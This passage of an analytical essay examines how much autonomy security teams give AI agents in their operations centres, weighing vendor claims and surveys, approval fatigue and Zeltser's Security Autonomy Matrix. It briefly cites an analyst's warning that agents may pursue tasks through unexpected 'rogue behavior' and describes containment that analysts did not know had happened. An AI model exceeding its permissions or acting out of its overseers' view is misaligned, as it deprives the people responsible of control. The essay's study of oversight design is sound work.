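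A median can hide every slow case. Suppose software resolves 90 of 100 incidents in 13 seconds, and the other ten wait three days for a person:

median = 13 seconds

mean = (90 × 13 seconds + 10 × 72 hours) / 100 ≈ 7.2 hours

At CBTS, at least half of the incidents must have closed within about 13 seconds, too fast for anyone to have read an approval request. Most were probably false alarms or routine cases, although the summary doesn't break them down. The ten slow incidents could well be the real attacks, since real attacks are the ones that need a sensitive action.

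Whether a 98% reduction leaves time for approval depends on how slow the response was before:

new time = old time × (1 − 0.98)

A three-day response would now take about 86 minutes, so an analyst could easily approve an isolation in that time, but a 30-minute response would take 36 seconds, which makes approval almost impossible. *Fight AI with AI* also advertises an MTTR of one minute or less, which must come mainly from cases that no person approves.

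Palo Alto Networks' *The Forrester Total Economic Impact™ of Cortex XSIAM* gives a more cautious figure, an 85% cut in MTTR. The company commissioned the study from the analyst firm Forrester, which interviewed customers who were presumably satisfied. Even so, an 85% cut leaves a response time seven and a half times as long as a 98% cut would.

*State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey by Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOC teams, found that users had cut investigation time by about a third on average. Only 18% reported a cut of more than half. Investigation is just one part of a response, so this doesn't refute the larger figures, but a typical buyer should probably expect a cut closer to a third than to 98%.

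### How much autonomy customers report

Darktrace's survey has the most direct question about approval. Darktrace and the research company AimPoint Group surveyed 1,540 security professionals in 14 countries in October and November 2025. Respondents chose the level that described AI's autonomy in their SOC "today". At the high level, AI can act independently and take some remediation actions. At the medium level, it can act with human approval, and at the low level it only makes recommendations.

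| Respondents | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14% | 70% | 13% |
| Chief information security officers (CISOs) | 18% | 75% | 5% |
| IT managers | 15% | 71% | 12% |
| Security architects | 9% | 61% | 25% |
| Threat analysts | 9% | 58% | 27% |

Darktrace sells a product that can act without approval, so it has some interest in presenting customers' caution as temporary. The low figure of 14% doesn't obviously serve that interest, which makes it more credible. The sample is a bigger problem, because most participants hold leadership roles, only 8% are operators, analysts or incident responders, and the smallest organizations have 500 employees.

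Darktrace thinks the practitioners' answers are more realistic, because executives tend to believe that their organizations have the most advanced technology. That is plausible, but analysts can also underestimate how much the AI does by itself. In the incident that Enriquez described, the analysts didn't know that Defender had disabled an account by itself, so they might honestly have answered "medium" if surveyed about AI autonomy that morning.

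Respondents could make this mistake because the wording lets them decide what counts as AI. Defender contains devices and quarantines files by default, using machine learning to detect threats. If respondents had counted such features, the share at the high level should be far above 14%. Most were probably thinking of newer agents based on language models, for which 14% is believable.

Darktrace also found that 74% of respondents are limiting AI's autonomy in their SOC until its outputs become easier to explain. Yet 89% say they already have good visibility into its reasoning, so at least 63% must have said both. They may want better explanations before trusting a product with containment than with a summary, or "good visibility" may just be easy to agree with.

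The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports an even lower figure. Among respondents whose organizations use AI for security, 7% describe their deployment as "fully autonomous", meaning that AI operates with very little oversight. That is roughly 5% of all 536 respondents. But respondents had to choose between this description and others such as "mature production" and "mission-critical", so a team whose AI isolates laptops without approval could have chosen one of those.

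The sponsor was Backslash, a security company, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security. All respondents came from organizations that use AI or plan to, so the survey can't show how common autonomous AI is among companies in general.

Bromiley comes closer to the question of which actions people would leave to AI. Respondents selected the areas in which they were confident in its decisions without human interaction:

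| Area | Confident |
|---|---|
| Threat classification | 49% |
| Vulnerability prioritization | 40% |
| Incident response | 37% |
| Alert triage | 37% |
| Confirming a real threat | 30% |
| Detecting unusual behavior | 29% |

More people trust AI to respond to an incident than to confirm that there is one, perhaps because they assume that somebody has already confirmed the threat. But responding to a false alarm can isolate a healthy laptop. Their trust also doesn't show which automated actions they have switched on. A further 39% of respondents use AI for "automated incident response", which could mean isolating machines or just opening a ticket. Neither this survey nor Darktrace's gives separate figures for isolating devices, disabling accounts and deleting email.

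Adoption surveys reveal even less about approval. BetaNews' *87 percent of organizations are turning to AI-powered SOC tools* reports on a survey of more than 700 security leaders by the security company Gurucul and Cybersecurity Insiders. The 87% includes organizations that are only evaluating a product, while 31% use AI across their main detection and response work. Security companies pay for much of this research. Rapid7 (2026), for instance, commissioned the analyst firm Omdia to survey 500 security professionals.

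### What vendors could count

All these surveys record what people believe or intend. Finding out how many customers let a product isolate laptops without approval would require counting their settings. Vendors of cloud products can usually do that because they store the settings on their own systems.

Palo Alto Networks reports that more than 1,000 customers of its Cortex products have enabled AgentiX. The figure does not show how many of them removed the approval requirement from any action. Darktrace has richer data. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes a Darktrace model of how organizations adopt AI, based on nearly 10,000 deployments. Darktrace could presumably use the same deployments to publish the share of customers in passive, confirmation and autonomous mode, which would be better evidence than another survey.

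Written policy is also a poor substitute for counting settings, because an approval rule that exists only in a policy document doesn't stop a workflow from running. Bromiley found that 41% of organizations use generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, while 39% use it informally with no policy. In a separate group, half of the senior leaders said they had a formal program for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners who answered the same question.

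### The argument over speed

Advocates of more autonomy mainly cite the speed of attacks. In the opinion piece *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) calls for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can detect and remove threats at machine speed. Palo Alto Networks' *The SOC Is Now Agentic* reports that attacks can take as little as 72 minutes from start to finish, up to four times as fast as a year earlier, and concludes that such attacks are making manual response obsolete.

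The conclusion is stronger than the number. An analyst who approves an isolation within five minutes uses about 7% of those 72 minutes. The investigation before that takes much longer. Prophet Security's respondents reported an average of about 75 minutes, which is longer than the entire attack. So 72 minutes is an excellent reason to let an agent investigate without waiting for anybody, but a much weaker reason to remove the approval at the end. (Palo Alto Networks' own defaults fit this reading better than its slogan does.)

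CrowdStrike's advertising cites a more extreme case, the record breakout time of 27 seconds. Approval is too slow to stop an attacker that fast, but a company that sets all its permissions for the fastest attacker also accepts more mistakes whenever the attacker is slower.

The number of agents is also a practical argument against relying on human approval. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands, and that human approval isn't always the recommended safeguard. If 1,000 agents each asked for one approval a day and each approval took two minutes, the company would need about 33 hours of reviewing every day. It would have to hire several people to do this or have reviewers spend less time on each request.

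Koh (2026) asks for outcomes instead of hype in *Why security leaders are cautious about agentic AI*. Bromiley's survey gives security leaders good reason for caution. About two-thirds of respondents said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. The share reporting significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% to 63% in a year. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor, thinks teams are now using the tools widely enough to notice their faults, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean the tools got worse.

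Another risk is that agents find unexpected ways to finish a task. In SiliconANGLE's *agentic AI security requires human oversight* (2026), the analyst Jon Oltsik warns that an agent will do whatever it can to accomplish its task, and that some of this may be "rogue behavior". He recommends controlling agents' identities and permissions, starting with finding out which agents exist and what they access. Such limits work even when nobody is available to approve an action, so they matter at least as much to a company that wants autonomy as to one that doesn't.

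### When people approve without checking

Approval protects a company only if the person giving it might refuse. An analyst who receives dozens of requests, nearly all correct, may stop reading them. Crowley argues that the biggest AI risk in a SOC is an analyst who trusts a bad tool, rather than the tool itself. Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent provides some evidence for this, since analysts missed far more malicious emails when they saw a mistaken "harmless" verdict.

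Reviewing a verdict isn't quite the same as approving an isolation, and people may take more care before they cut off a colleague's laptop. But suppose that an approver catches half of the mistakes. How much this helps depends on how many mistakes there are:

| Precision of 1,000 proposed containments | Mistakes | Mistakes prevented | Correct containments delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, Microsoft's figure | 10 | 5 | 990 |
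| 88%, from Canale's simulation | 120 | 60 | 880 |

At 99% precision, the company delays 198 correct containments for each mistake it prevents, and at 88% it delays about 15. For ordinary laptops, the delay looks like a poor trade at 99% but might be worthwhile at 88% during office hours. For the server that handles everyone's logins, it could be worthwhile even at 99%, because a single mistake might stop the whole company from working.

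More accurate products also make inattention more likely. An analyst who receives five requests a week from a product with 99% precision will see a mistaken one about every 20 weeks, and it is hard to stay suspicious for that long. One-click approval in a mobile app, which Darktrace offers, starts a response sooner but also makes it easier to approve a request without checking it.

Rather than simply remove the approval step, a company could ask for approval less often, so that each request stands out, and show the evidence before the agent's recommendation. It could also check whether its approvers read the requests. If they accepted 300 in a row after a few seconds each, they probably didn't. A manager could also occasionally insert a harmless request that ought to be refused, much as Bono planted mistakes in the trial.

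One respondent to Bromiley's survey compared AI to a "digital intern" whose work needs checking, and worried that a team that never does the work won't have the skills to take over when the AI fails. Clicking "approve" doesn't maintain those skills, but investigating a few cases from the beginning might.

### Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix

The Security Autonomy Matrix, which Zeltser published in August 2026, helps a company decide how much autonomy to give AI for each kind of action and record the decision. It is a table with one row for each security workflow in which a mistaken action by AI would be harmful or hard to reverse.

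Zeltser's summary for the SANS Institute divides agents' actions into five classes: read, write, send, spend and delete. Each class gets one of five levels of autonomy:

- **Manual:** a person does all the work.
- **Advisory:** the AI recommends an action, and a person carries it out.
- **Supervised:** the AI carries out the action after a person approves it.
- **Conditional:** the AI acts within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions.
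- **Independent:** the AI acts on its own, and a person audits its actions afterwards.

Advisory corresponds to "recommends only" and supervised to "waits for approval". Zeltser considers the step from supervised to conditional the biggest because the AI can then act without a person approving each action.

A security leader chooses a level of autonomy by weighing how much damage a mistake could do against how quickly someone could reverse it. If reversal would come too late, a person should approve the action first. Sometimes the company can make the action easier to reverse instead. An agent that moves phishing messages into a recoverable quarantine can safely have more autonomy than one that permanently deletes them.

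The rest of the row names the person who answers for the AI's actions, the point at which somebody can approve or reverse them, the remaining risk, and the events that reopen the decision. For a hypothetical company that wants to protect its laptops at night, it might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Contain a compromised computer |
| Autonomy | Read logs: independent. Isolate an ordinary laptop: conditional, at most ten an hour. Isolate a server: supervised |
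| Accountable person | The head of the SOC |
| Gate | An analyst approves server isolations beforehand and can release laptops afterwards |
| Residual risk | A healthy laptop stays offline until morning. The hourly cap limits how many |
| Reevaluation trigger | Two mistaken isolations in a quarter, a new version of the agent, or June 30 |

The expiry date may be the most useful part, because vendors' settings normally stay in force until someone changes them. Zeltser wants an agent to earn its autonomy through its record and lose it after too many mistakes. Zeltser would also review the decision after a significant change to the model, since the agent earned its autonomy under the old one. A company using Defender could sensibly do the same whenever Microsoft adds a new action to attack disruption.

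Many companies don't yet keep the record this requires. In Bromiley's survey, only 25% track the share of real threats that their AI catches, and 17% track its false-positive rate. Time and cost savings are the most common measure, at 45%. An agent that saves many hours by closing alerts about real attacks would do well on that measure and might get more autonomy.

The five classes are also rather coarse for incident response. Isolating a laptop, disabling an administrator's account, closing an alert and adding a comment to a ticket all seem to count as "write", so the hypothetical row had to separate laptops from servers. The rule about reversal should also include the time it takes to notice a mistake, because an analyst can reopen a closed alert in seconds but may need months to discover that it was real.

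Zeltser recommends enforcing each row of the matrix through the product's settings, or through a manual check where the settings fall short. In AgentiX, a company can enforce "supervised" by keeping isolation marked as sensitive. Attack disruption has no documented equivalent, so a company that lists its login servers as "supervised" would have to exclude them from automatic containment and have its own analysts ready to respond.
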